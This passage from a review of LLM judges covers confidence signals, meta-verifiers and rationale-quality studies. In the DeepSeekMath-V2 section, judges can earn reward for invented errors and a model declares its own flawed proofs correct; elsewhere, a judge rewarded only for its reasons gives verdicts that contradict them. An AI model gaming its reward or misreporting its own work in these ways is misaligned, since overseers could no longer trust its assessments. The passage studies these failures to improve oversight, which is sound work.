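Indeed's internal data gave a more mixed picture. GPT-4.1-mini answered several questions about each generated text, and Qi and colleagues compared *VERDI* with the verdict probability and, for some questions, with a confidence rating from 0 to 100 that the judge stated itself:

| What the judge checks | Verdict probability | Stated confidence | *VERDI* |
|---|---|---|---|
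| Whether the text attributes any facts | 0.912 | 0.851 | 0.806 |
| Accuracy of attributed facts | 0.716 | 0.632 | 0.825 |
| Accuracy of job details | 0.706 | – | 0.915 |
| Relevance of skills | 0.840 | 0.610 | 0.877 |
| Logical plausibility | 0.905 | – | 0.905 |
| Grammar | 0.995 | – | 1.000 |
| Overpromising | 0.602 | 0.735 | 0.459 |

*VERDI* did best where the judge had to compare specific claims with a document, which gives the analysis a structure to measure. It did worse than the verdict probability on the simple check for whether any facts were attributed, and no better than chance on overpromising, where there is usually no list of claims to verify. Some of these scores are based on very few errors. On the first question, the judge assessed 98.7 per cent of 476 texts correctly, leaving about six wrong verdicts.

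*VERDI*'s clearest win is on job details, where the lack of a verdict-only baseline also matters most. The new prompt applied stricter criteria than the people who had labelled the data, and the judge's measured accuracy fell from 95.6 to 82.1 per cent, or from about 21 errors to about 85. A stricter judge mostly adds fails, so most of the new errors were probably fails of texts that the annotators had passed. A signal that only detected whether the verdict was a fail would therefore predict errors well on such data. Some of these "errors" may have been correct verdicts, since a later review across the company's questions confirmed that 67 labels were out of date.

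How well the signal works also depends on how a program reads the steps. When Qi and colleagues used step–verdict alignment by itself, matching phrases gave an AUROC of 0.821 on attributed facts, compared with 0.666 for the small language model. On the relevance of skills, where the analyses were less regular, phrase matching scored 0.528 and the small model 0.886. Someone who reported the better method for each question would overstate how well the signal works, unless they chose the method on separate data.

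### When the verdict probability works

The verdict probability is not always as poor as it was on the public benchmarks. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had three open models solve mathematics problems and then judge their own solutions with a yes or no. They read the probability of "yes" immediately after the prompt, before the judge had written anything:

| Judge | School word problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) |
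|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.848 | 0.822 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.873 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.697 | 0.696 |

These AUROCs come from older models than those in *VERDI* and required no labelled data. Some of the difference may come from the different tasks, and some from the analysis that *VERDI*'s judges write, because reasoning first tends to concentrate the probability on one verdict. In an extreme case, when GPT-4o chose the better of two responses in the RewardBench tests by Wang and colleagues, writing a brief explanation first cut the average standard deviation of its probabilities from 0.065 to 0.002.

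Reasoning can reverse how an answer's probability relates to whether the answer is right. Althoubi fitted a combination of six confidence signals to the answers of Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without a reasoning trace. A higher probability counted in favour of the answer being right when the model ran without the trace, but against it when the model ran with one. At 32 billion parameters the direction was the same in both modes, so the reversal is not a general rule, but it is a good reason to check the direction on labelled cases whenever the judge or its settings change.

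A judge that must write an analysis can also give a verdict without one in a separate call, and the probability of that second verdict might be more informative than that of the first. The extra call adds cost, but it is short. Where the provider hides token probabilities, as OpenAI does for GPT-5.4-mini when its reasoning is switched on, the text may be the only signal available from a single call. On that judge, *VERDI*'s AUROCs on the public benchmarks ranged from 0.66 to 0.80.

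### Moving to a new task

A signal fitted to one kind of judgment often does much worse on another. When Qi and colleagues fitted *VERDI* to Indeed's data, its AUROC was 0.855 on held-out cases of the same kind, 0.631 on FEVER and 0.517 on SummEval. Weights fitted to FEVER transferred better, with AUROCs of 0.761 on Indeed's data and 0.623 on SummEval.

Qi and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the surface features. On Indeed's data, the four surface features alone had an AUROC of 0.843, slightly better than all seven features together, but they did not transfer between domains. Length, for example, depends on the task. A 200-word analysis might be unusually long for a check on one job title but unusually short for a check on a news summary. Step–verdict alignment means the same thing in both domains, but it was a weak signal by itself, with AUROCs of 0.529 on FEVER and 0.562 on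 SummEval.

Changing the judge seems to hurt prediction less than changing the task. Weights fitted to GPT-4.1-mini's analyses scored between 0.66 and 0.69 on the three Qwen models' analyses, about as well as weights fitted to the Qwen models' own analyses.

Other fitted signals have the same weakness. Gulati and Wunder trained a classifier on the judge's internal activations. It beat the verdict probability in five of six tests on the type of problem it was trained on, but lost in five of six on the other set of problems. Numerical precision and the length limit also changed, so the type of problem may not be the only cause. Althoubi's combination of six signals was no better on new benchmarks than measuring how often a model's repeated answers agreed.

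Using such a signal on a new task therefore requires labelled verdicts from that task. Without them, a signal that needs no fitting is safer, such as agreement between repeated runs or the verdict's probability measured before the judge writes its analysis.

### How many errors the flags catch

Qi and colleagues also tested *VERDI* as a way to choose which verdicts people should review. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, they flagged the verdicts with the lowest scores on three of Indeed's questions:

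| What the judge checks | Verdicts right before review | Flagged | Errors caught | Unflagged verdicts right, as reported | Unflagged verdicts right, as implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed facts | 83.0% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 95.3% | 94.0% |
| Job details | 83.7% | 22.9% | 87.7% | 97.1% | 97.4% |
| Relevance of skills | 88.3% | 22.2% | 79.3% | 96.8% | 96.9% |

The last column comes from a formula that Gulati and Wunder prove. If a share e of all verdicts are wrong, and reviewing a share b of them catches a share r of the errors, then

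share of unflagged verdicts that are wrong = e × (1 − r) / (1 − b).

The reported and implied figures nearly agree for two of the questions. For attributed facts, the reported 95.3 per cent is a little too high. About 62 of the 364 verdicts were wrong. The 64 flagged verdicts included 44 of these errors, which leaves about 18 among the other 300, so about 94 per cent of those 300 were right.

These results are useful if they hold up. A random sample of 64 verdicts would contain about 11 errors, and the flagged verdicts contained about four times as many. Between 42 and 69 per cent of the flagged verdicts were wrong, depending on the question, so reviewers would spend most of their time on false alarms only for the question about the relevance of skills.

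The result for attributed facts may be overstated, though. A flag that catches 71 per cent of errors and leaves 93 per cent of right verdicts unflagged has an AUROC of 0.82. *VERDI*'s full score had an AUROC of only 0.73 on the same question, which would require it to rank verdicts worse than chance on either side of the cut-off. More likely, Qi and colleagues calculated the flags from a model that had already seen those verdicts, or chose the cut-off that worked best on them.

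AUROC can also be a poor guide when there is time to review only a few verdicts, because it reflects performance across every possible number of reviews. On the school word problems, Gulati and Wunder found that Qwen2.5's verdict probability had a slightly higher AUROC than the classifier trained on its activations, 0.873 against 0.858. But reviewing only the lowest-scoring 5 per cent of answers caught 31 per cent of the errors when the answers were ranked by verdict probability and 40 per cent when they were ranked by the classifier. For a team that can check only one verdict in twenty, the share of errors caught at that level is a better basis for comparing signals than AUROC.

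## Checking whether the stated reasons are correct

Hedging, length and the arrangement of steps can hint at a wrong verdict, but they don't show whether the judge's reasons are true. In the coat example, a program looking for these signs would have found none in the rationale with the bad multiplication. A reader has to be able to do the multiplication to catch the mistake. The knowledge needed to check a judge's reasons can come from an expert's notes on the same work, or from a meta-verifier, a second model that checks those reasons.

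### Proofs with an expert's notes

For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong and colleagues tested judges on 888 proofs by language models, at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral exams. Experts noted the first fatal error in each flawed proof, any recoverable errors before it, and what was wrong. Each judge then received two scores. The first counts only right verdicts. For the second, gpt-oss-120b acted as meta-verifier, comparing the judge's output with the expert's notes and giving credit like this:

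| What the judge does with a flawed proof | Credit |
|---|---|
| Fails it, and finds the fatal error and every recoverable error before it, with no significant false accusation | 1 |
| Fails it and finds the fatal error, but misses a lesser one or adds a minor false accusation | 0.75 |
| Fails it for reasons that match the expert's poorly | 0.5 |
| Passes it | 0 |

One of the proofs tries to show that the circle is the shortest closed curve around a given area. Its fatal error is that it shows a shortest curve would have to be a circle, but not that a shortest curve exists. An earlier step also mixes up two sign conventions, which is easy to repair. A judge that reports both problems gets full credit. One that reports only the missing existence argument gets 0.75, and one that reports only the sign error gets 0.5.

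These are the results for five of the eleven judges, with the last column calculated from the two before it:

| Judge | Sound proofs accepted | The same, after checking reasons | Flawed proofs rejected | The same, after checking reasons | Average credit per right rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 0.79 |
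| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 82.3% | 66.9% | 51.5% | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 93.8% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 0.92 |

Since 55.1 is about three quarters of 73.3, GPT-5.5's right rejections earned an average of about 0.75 credit for their reasons. The share with poorly matched reasons could be anywhere from almost none to about half. GPT-5.5 would average 0.75 if it always found the fatal error but always missed something minor, or if half of its rejections matched the expert's notes perfectly and the other half matched them poorly.

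The average is more informative for Claude Opus 4.8. Its average of 0.92 means that at least about 70 per cent of its correct rejections earned full credit and at most about 15 per cent matched poorly. The model missed most of the flawed proofs, but when it rejected one, it usually had the right reason. These figures are approximate, because the small drop in its score on sound proofs suggests that the same outputs didn't always count as passes under both scores.

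Scores on sound proofs barely change because a judge that passes a sound proof automatically gets full credit, whether it checked every line or read carelessly. When a judge fails a proof, it points to an error that someone can look for, but the only way to check a pass is to go through the whole proof again to confirm that it has no errors.

The scoring is also strict. Under the meta-verifier's instructions, a proof with even a recoverable error is incorrect, so a judge that accepts an otherwise good proof with one notation slip gets no credit. Some of the missed flaws may therefore be harmless.

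As a meta-verifier with access to an expert's notes, gpt-oss-120b agreed with experts' assessments of the judges 96.7 per cent of the time. When it judged the proofs itself without the notes, it rejected only 38.7 per cent of the flawed ones. Its reliability as a meta-verifier therefore comes largely from the notes. This makes it useful for evaluating judges, but it can't flag wrong verdicts on new proofs, which have no expert notes.

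### How often right verdicts have wrong reasons

Three other studies measure the quality of reasons in different ways and get very different results. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges' reasons with people's. It focuses on reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training and increasingly write out reasons before scoring. Annotators had chosen the better of two responses and explained why. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, and the researchers kept the examples with three to seven points. Each judge listed five reasons and then chose a response.

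Another model then matched the judge's reasons to the annotator's points, scoring each match from 0 to 1. Each reason could match only one point, so a single vague reason couldn't earn credit for several. The resulting measure is

rationale consistency = average over examples of (total match score / number of points the annotator made).

In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a game called Tips, with a "count limit 100". The annotator preferred the second response because the first left out the game's name, used hashtags and ran over 100 characters, but noted that the second left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose the second response. o3's reasoning included three of the annotator's four points, and o3-mini's included none. o3-mini favored the second response for its emoji and for a heading that labeled it as under 100 characters, but didn't count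 the characters in either response.

Across 19 models, accuracy ranged only from about 76 to 82 per cent, while rationale consistency ranged from about 0.2 to 0.4. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50 per cent lower. Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model hiding its aims during training. Their results don't show that. They show only that a judge can choose well while missing the considerations people identify.

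A rationale consistency of 0.4 also doesn't mean that 60 per cent of a judge's reasons are wrong. The judge may have good reasons that the annotator didn't think of. When the annotator made seven points, a judge limited to five reasons can't score above 5/7. The annotator's points can also be debatable. The request for advertisements didn't specify that its limit was in characters, and the first response contains fewer than 100 words in total, so a judge that took the limit to mean words would find no violation. The average includes examples where the judge chose the wrong response, so it doesn't measure how often right verdicts rest on bad reasons.

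Li and colleagues got closer to such a rate by planting errors in answers. GPT-4o wrote a flawed version of each correct answer, with one error of a known type: an invented fact, a reversed logical relationship, a missing qualification that turned a cautious claim into an absolute one, or a missing condition. Seven judges chose the better answer in each pair and explained their choice in a few sentences. When a judge chose correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was shown the planted error, decided whether the explanation identified it.

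Claude judged that 622 of the 700 rationales behind correct verdicts identified the error. A person reviewed all 78 rationales Claude rejected and 42 it accepted, and disagreed with ten of the rejections and none of the acceptances. Accepting those ten raises the share of good rationales from 89 to about 90 per cent. However, the reviewer could see Claude's decisions and may have been inclined to agree with them.

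The share was less certain on a harder set of questions, each of which at least one judge had got wrong. It ranged from 44 to 92 per cent, but few rationales were available for each judge, so the 95 per cent interval for the lowest share, Gemini 2.5 Flash's, runs from 11 to 78 per cent. Because the share counts only right verdicts, it can also make a judge that is seldom right look better than it is. GPT-4o-mini identified the planted error in 75 per cent of its right verdicts on this set, but it was right so rarely that only 20 per cent of all its judgments combined a right verdict with a good reason, compared with 77 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

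### Right verdicts about insecure code

Bad reasons were much more common in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026), in which models looked for security flaws in C and C++ code. The paper opens with an example of use-after-free, a flaw in which a program releases a piece of memory and then uses it again. An outdated comment suggests that a certain function releases an entry's memory, but the function only removes the entry from an index. The code releases the memory a few lines later and then uses it. A model correctly called the code vulnerable, but it relied on the comment and attributed the flaw to the wrong function. An engineer who trusted this explanation could repair the wrong line and leave the flaw in place.

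Their auditing system, VERA, makes the model fill in a structured record instead of writing free text. The record lists the relevant variables and operations, the paths that the program can take, each change in the state of the memory, and the verdict. VERA then checks the record against the code and looks for contradictions within it, mostly with ordinary programs and sometimes with a language model. Hu and colleagues ran it on the records of six models for 851 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one. These are the shares of records that failed five of the automatic checks:

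| What VERA checks | Failed when the verdict was right | Failed when the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Variables and operations are listed correctly | 51% | 48% |
| Every path the analysis uses has been declared | 23% | 22% |
| The trace leaves out no relevant operation | 31% | 31% |
| Changes in the state of memory are correct | 39% | 39% |
| The verdict follows from the record | 64% | 59% |

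As warnings of a wrong verdict, these checks are useless. Treated as a flag, each has an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.50.

The likely explanation is that the verdicts were not much better than guesses. In a smaller audit of four models on 64 of the pairs, accuracy ranged from 46 to 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The models often called both versions of a function vulnerable, so one verdict was right and the other wrong, with much the same reasoning behind both.

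A simple model of guessing also helps explain why Hu and colleagues found so many more bad reasons than Li and colleagues. Suppose a judge choosing between two options either finds the real flaw or guesses. Its wrong verdicts are then all unlucky guesses, and it should have about as many lucky ones. If its accuracy is a, lucky guesses make up about

(1 − a) / a

of its right verdicts. That is 5 per cent at an accuracy of 95 per cent, 11 per cent at 90, 33 per cent at 75 and 82 per cent at 55. On the full set of planted errors, most judges were over 90 per cent accurate on most types of question, so the formula predicts roughly the 10 per cent of bad rationales that Li and colleagues found. Real judges also have hunches and partial knowledge, so this is only a rough guide. But it suggests that reasons most need checking where the verdicts are least accurate, and that good reasons there would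 be especially informative.

VERA may also be too strict. Hu and colleagues tested it by inserting errors into records, and on three of the checks it caught every inserted error with almost no false alarms. But they excluded problems that already existed in the original records, so a check that regularly flagged harmless features of ordinary records could still have done well. VERA reported contradictions in about 60 per cent of records, and it is hard to know how many of these would mislead a reader.

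In the audit's detailed results, 55 to 61 per cent of the claims based on outside knowledge, such as references to known bugs, were wrong, and 19 to 34 per cent of responses relied on assumptions that the auditors couldn't verify from the code. The abstract also states that about 60 per cent of right verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the detailed results don't show that.

### Training a judge to give real reasons

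Without an expert's notes, the meta-verifier has to judge whether a reported error exists. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to do this as part of a system for writing and checking mathematical proofs. They argue that checking a reported error is easier than finding one, because the report indicates where to look.

They began with an ordinary judge, which summarises any problems it finds in a proof and then gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. Experts had scored the training proofs in the same way. If s is the expert's score and s′ is the judge's, the judge earned

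reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|),

where format is 1 if the output contains both a summary and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise.

This reward does not depend on whether the problems the judge reports are real. If a proof deserves 0, a judge that gives it 0 for an invented error gets the same reward as one that finds the true error. As long as the judge can tell from other clues that the proof is probably bad, training does not favour honest checking over a plausible accusation.

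To fix this, experts scored a sample of the judge's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1 by how accurate and well justified they were, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to predict these scores. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the judge's score. The second check matters because a judge can point to something real but judge it too harshly. In 94 of its 95 false rejections in *AdvancedMathBench*, GPT-5.5 treated things like conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation as serious errors.

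The judge then trained on a reward with three parts:

reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × quality,

where quality is the meta-verifier's score. Here is how the change would affect four invented analyses of a proof that deserves 0, all in the right format:

| The judge's analysis | Score given | Quality | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the real error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents an error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
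| Finds the real error but treats it as minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Finds nothing wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because the parts are multiplied, good reasons can't make up for a wrong score, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues also multiplied a reward for the verdict by a reward for the reasons. When they rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. The verdict contradicted the reasoning in 16.5 per cent of judgments when they added the two rewards, compared with 0.9 per cent when they multiplied them.

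With the three-part reward, the average quality of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs not used in training, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. A judge's reasons can apparently improve a good deal without its verdicts becoming more accurate, and someone who tracked only the verdicts would have missed the improvement. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and these quality scores, so some of the rise may reflect a judge that had learned what this meta-verifier accepts. New scores from experts would be much better evidence that the analyses improved.

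In other experiments, rewarding good reasons did improve verdicts. Kong and colleagues trained one judge on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and reasons, using a meta-verifier that could see the experts' notes. On 94 held-out proofs, balanced F1 was 66.4 for the first judge and 69.0 for the second, a small difference on a small test. Wang and colleagues found larger gains in the same kind of comparison. A 14-billion-parameter judge scored 70.0 per cent on JudgeBench when they rewarded only its verdicts and 79.1 per cent when they also rewarded its reasons. For a 30-billion-parameter judge, the scores were 75.7 and 82.0 per cent.

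During training, though, both kinds of judge in that study earned almost the same reward for their verdicts. The advantage appeared on new benchmarks. Perhaps superficial clues work well enough on familiar material that good reasons matter little until those clues stop working. That would fit the result from Shao and colleagues, who measured accuracy on proofs from the same collection as the training data.

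Rewarding verdicts alone can also make the reasons worse. In the same experiments by Wang and colleagues, it lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while rewarding both verdicts and reasons raised it to 0.37. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18 to 62 per cent when only verdicts were rewarded, and fell to almost zero when both were.

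Shao and colleagues used the same approach to make a model assess its own proofs honestly. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws. They then gave the proof's score a weight of 0.76 and the self-assessment a weight of 0.24, and rewarded the self-assessment only for an accurate score and genuine reasons. This rewards the model for admitting errors, and rewards it more for fixing them. It gets 0 for a worthless proof that it claims is perfect, 0.24 for the same proof if it correctly explains what is wrong, and 1 for a perfect proof with an accurate assessment.

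### Labelling proofs without an expert

Once a meta-verifier exists, it can help decide whether a new proof is sound. Shao and colleagues needed labels for new proofs to continue training their judge, and produced them in three steps:

1. The judge analyses the proof n times, independently.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier makes m separate checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
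3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis contains a confirmed problem, the proof gets 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Suppose n is 8, m is 5 and k is 2. Five analyses find nothing wrong, one gives the proof 0.5 and two give it 0. If the meta-verifier confirms both analyses that gave 0, the proof gets 0. If it confirms only one of them, there may be a real problem but the evidence is too weak, so the proof goes to an expert or is discarded. If it confirms none of the three analyses that found a problem, the proof gets 1.

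Under pessimistic verification, by contrast, any one of those three objections would be enough to reject the proof. With the judge from the earlier example, which wrongly failed 21 per cent of sound work, eight independent runs would reject 85 per cent of sound proofs. Suppose that each of the meta-verifier's checks has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly confirming an invented problem. A majority of five checks would then confirm it only 6 per cent of the time, and only about 9 per cent of sound proofs would have a confirmed problem in at least one of the eight analyses. Fewer than 1 per cent would have confirmed problems in at least two, the number needed to mislabel a sound proof when k is 2.

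A meta-verifier's repeated checks, like a judge's repeated runs, are unlikely to be independent. A meta-verifier built from the same model as the judge seems especially likely to make the same mistakes as the judge, and Shao and colleagues eventually trained one model to do both jobs.

The procedure also has the same limitation as the scoring in *AdvancedMathBench*. The meta-verifier checks only the problems that the judge reports. If none of the n analyses mentions an error, the meta-verifier has nothing to confirm, and the flawed proof gets a 1. As with repeated verdicts, more analyses don't help with errors that the judge never detects.

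In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels completely replaced human ones, and Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment. Experts who marked the finished system's proofs found that it solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates and most of the remaining one. Its proofs for the 11 solved problems passed all 64 of the system's own checks. These results are encouraging for the system as a whole, but they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

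### Ranking explanations that share a verdict

Mathematical errors are usually definite enough to confirm or dismiss. A judge's reasons for choosing between two pieces of ordinary writing are harder to check, because several may be true and the question is whether they are good enough. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents DeCert, a method for this kind of judgment. It requires data on which response people preferred, but not on their reasons.

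In one of their examples, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A gives the correct answer, 6.62 hours, while Response B makes a unit conversion error and gives about five minutes. Two rationales both conclude that Response A is better, but one identifies the conversion error, while the other accepts five minutes as factually correct and favors Response A mainly for its presentation. A reward based on the verdict would be the same for both.

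DeCert gives each rationale three scores between 0 and 1:

- Soundness measures whether its claims are true and follow from one another. A conclusion can't score higher than the weakest claim it depends on.
- Coverage measures how many of the important differences between the responses it deals with. A separate model lists these differences without seeing the rationale.
- Decision support measures whether the confirmed claims are enough to justify the verdict.

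The overall quality score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a very low score on one keeps the overall score low even when the other two are high. The rationale that found the conversion error scored 0.94 for soundness, 1 for coverage and 1 for decision support, or 0.98 overall. The other scored 0.23, 0.5 and 1, or 0.49 overall. Its verdict followed from its claims, but those claims were partly false.

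Decision support uses the worst case for the verdict on any criterion the rationale doesn't settle. For technical questions, correctness has a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. If a rationale establishes only that Response A is fully better on correctness, Response B could still be better on everything else, so the margin in favour of A is 0.40 − 0.60, or −0.20. If the rationale also establishes that A follows the instructions better, the margin becomes 0.65 − 0.35, or 0.30, and the verdict for A holds regardless of how the responses compare on completeness and clarity.

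To create training data, Sun and colleagues collected eight judgments of each pair of responses from two models. When all the usable judgments had the right verdict and the scores of the best and worst rationales differed by more than 0.25, they trained a new judge to prefer the better rationale. These pairs of rationales contain no information about which verdict is right, since both reach the same one.

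The new judge's verdicts improved anyway. The researchers counted a comparison as correct only if the judge chose the right response in both orders. Adding the new pairs to verdict-based training raised this measure from 46.7 to 52.9 per cent on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle differences and resistance to style, and from 39.1 to 42.6 per cent on JudgeBench. Some of the gain may come from having more training examples, since about 3,000 of the roughly 8,000 pairs in the full set were new. Both scores are also low, given that a judge guessing independently in each order would get 25 per cent.

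The rationales also improved, and the evidence for this is better than for DeepSeekMath-V2 because the measure was not used in training. On the examples that Wang and colleagues built from annotators' explanations, the judge's reasons scored 0.21 before training, 0.22 after training without the new pairs, and 0.26 after training with them.

Sun and colleagues also tested what each score can detect by deliberately damaging 2,000 judgments. The table gives the share of damaged judgments for which each score fell noticeably:

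| Damage | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% |
| Key issues removed | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
| Verdict reversed | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

Checking whether the claims are true almost never reveals that the verdict contradicts them, and checking whether the verdict follows from the claims usually misses invented evidence. A score for overall quality detects most cases of both problems, but it also fell in about a fifth of the cases where the researchers had only added true but irrelevant details.

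Omissions are the hardest flaws to catch. DeCert checks for them against a list of important issues, which another model writes. On 500 examples with human annotations, GPT-4o-mini, the model that Sun and colleagues chose, recovered only 29 per cent of the issues that people had identified. The larger GPT-4o recovered no more than 30 per cent. A rationale could therefore omit the main reason to prefer one response and still get a high score for coverage, if the list omitted it too.

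## When convincing reasoning hides a wrong verdict

An expert's notes or a meta-verifier can reveal that a judge's reasons are false, but most people who use a judge have neither, so they rely on whether the rationale convinces them. In the coat example, the rationale that adds the two discounts reads well. Researchers have measured how often wrong verdicts come with convincing rationales, and whether readers can tell that the verdicts are wrong.

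### Rationales that fit the wrong verdict

*PRIMEAPE* contains 2,205 pairs of responses to 243 instructions in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. For each pair, an annotator picked the better response or marked a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote two or three sentences to justify each choice. Twelve LLM judges, ranging from Phi-4-mini to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compared the same responses. A judge's verdict counts as wrong if it differs from the annotator's.

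By that standard, the judges were often wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, agreed with the annotators 69 per cent of the time when it gave verdicts without rationales. Always choosing the annotators' most common answer would have agreed with them 66 per cent of the time. Annotators called 95 per cent of the safety comparisons a tie, but the judges often named a winner.

The researchers then read 390 of the judges' rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without seeing the instructions or the responses, and noted which preference each one expressed or that they couldn't tell. They correctly identified the judge's verdict from 87 per cent of the rationales when it was wrong and 85 per cent when it was right. Only 2 per cent of the rationales for wrong verdicts seemed to them to express the annotator's preference, and most of the rest were unclear.

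Going by these figures, a check for rationales that don't clearly express their verdict would flag 13 per cent of the wrong verdicts and 15 per cent of the right ones. Its AUROC would be 0.49, no better than guessing. Checking whether the rationale supports the verdict can catch cases like Ekekezie's, where models stated the right drug dose and then rejected it. But in *PRIMEAPE*, the readers noted reasoning that contradicted its own conclusion in less than 2 per cent of the rationales.

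The researchers also automated this check with a small language model trained to decide whether one text implies another. On the same rationales, it recovered the judge's verdict 79 per cent of the time when the verdict was right and 70 per cent when it was wrong. This gap probably came from the model's own mistakes, since the human readers found no such gap. Someone using only the model would have concluded that a mismatch between rationale and verdict is a weak sign of a wrong verdict.

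### Comparing the judge's reasons with a person's

A different measure, coverage, did distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. Coverage is the average probability, according to the same small model, that the judge's rationale implies each sentence of the annotator's. On a scale from 0 to 100, coverage was 36 for right verdicts and 21 for wrong ones in joint calls, in which the judge assessed all five criteria at once, and 39 and 23 in separate calls.

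Nobody can calculate coverage for a new comparison, though, because it requires a person's reasons for that comparison. Someone who has those reasons also knows the person's preference and can check the verdict against it directly.

Part of the gap also comes from how coverage is measured. An annotator who prefers Response A writes things like "Response A is the best overall", which a rationale in favour of Response B can't imply. Coverage would therefore be lower for wrong verdicts even if the judge had noticed everything the annotator did. The researchers also did not check the coverage scores against human assessments.

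In one of their examples, two responses listed the unique selling points of an online survey tool. The annotator preferred Response A because it was richer and more detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred Response B because its points distinguished the tool from its competitors, while Response A mixed in general benefits of online software. Gemini's verdict counts as wrong because it differs from the annotator's, but its reason is good, and plenty of people would find it better than the annotator's.

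Only one person labelled each pair before a reviewer checked it, so there is no estimate of how often two annotators would disagree. Some of the "wrong" verdicts are probably defensible opinions. The five best judges unanimously contradicted the annotator on 9 per cent of comparisons, and in 57 per cent of those cases they preferred one response where the annotator saw a tie. A judge can justify such a preference using only true remarks about a small difference between the responses.

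### Asking for rationales did not fix the verdicts

*PRIMEAPE* also tested whether judges agree with people more often when they must write a short rationale before each verdict. It measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "A", "B" and "tie", which weights each answer equally. Requesting rationales raised macro-F1 by 1.4 points in joint calls and lowered it by 1.5 points in separate calls.

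The gain in joint calls came mostly from verdicts becoming easier to extract. The three judges that most often failed to give a readable verdict gained 7.0 points on average, while their share of readable verdicts rose by 10.9 percentage points. The seven judges that reliably gave readable verdicts gained nothing in joint calls and lost 2.0 points in separate calls.

The drop from using separate calls was largest for truthfulness, at 4.6 points. Annotators called 72 per cent of the truthfulness comparisons a tie. A judge that has to write only about truthfulness may look for a difference to write about, although the researchers did not test this explanation. Rationales were also twice as long in separate calls, at 65 words instead of 33. Peng and colleagues had found that checking one requirement at a time made verdicts on long coding records more accurate, but that doesn't seem to hold for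 short comparisons with rationales.

### Whether people can tell by reading

The readers in *PRIMEAPE* had to say what a rationale concluded. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave readers the harder task of judging whether a model's answer to a question was correct, with or without seeing the model's justification. These justifications supported answers rather than a judge's verdicts, but the reader is in much the same position, since in both cases a model has reached a conclusion and argued for it.

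They define error verifiability as how well a justification helps a reader tell whether the answer is correct. Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of this, because it rewards a reader who accepts everything when most answers are right. Zhu and colleagues therefore sort the answers into four groups and average the reader's accuracy over them:

balanced verifiability = ¼ × (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)

Each term is the reader's accuracy with the justification, on one group:

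- a₁: wrong answers that the reader accepted without it
- a₂: wrong answers that the reader rejected without it
- a₃: right answers that the reader rejected without it
- a₄: right answers that the reader accepted without it

A reader who accepts everything scores 0 on the first two groups and 1 on the last two, for an average of 0.5 out of a possible 1.

In the human part of the study, 19 undergraduates assessed answers to 40 competition-style mathematics problems. Each student judged eight answers without the justification and eight others with it. They were right 83.6 per cent of the time without it and 80.9 per cent with it. With about 150 judgments in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that justifications made the students less accurate. But it gives no sign that justifications helped these students, who could already do most of the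 checking themselves.

Three small models did the same task. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy rose from 55 per cent without the justification to 85 per cent with it. When they could reason briefly first, they reached 85 per cent without it, so the justification apparently substituted for their own reasoning. However, the researchers had chosen the 40 problems so that the models' immediate verdicts would be wrong about half the time, which makes the 55 per cent lower than it would be on ordinary problems.

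### More capable models, more convincing mistakes

Zhu and colleagues then used the three small models as readers of answers from seven other models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, five of the seven scored as follows:

| Model that wrote the answer | Answers that were right | Wrong answers first accepted, then rejected after reading | Wrong answers first rejected, still rejected after reading | Balanced verifiability |
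|---|---|---|---|---|
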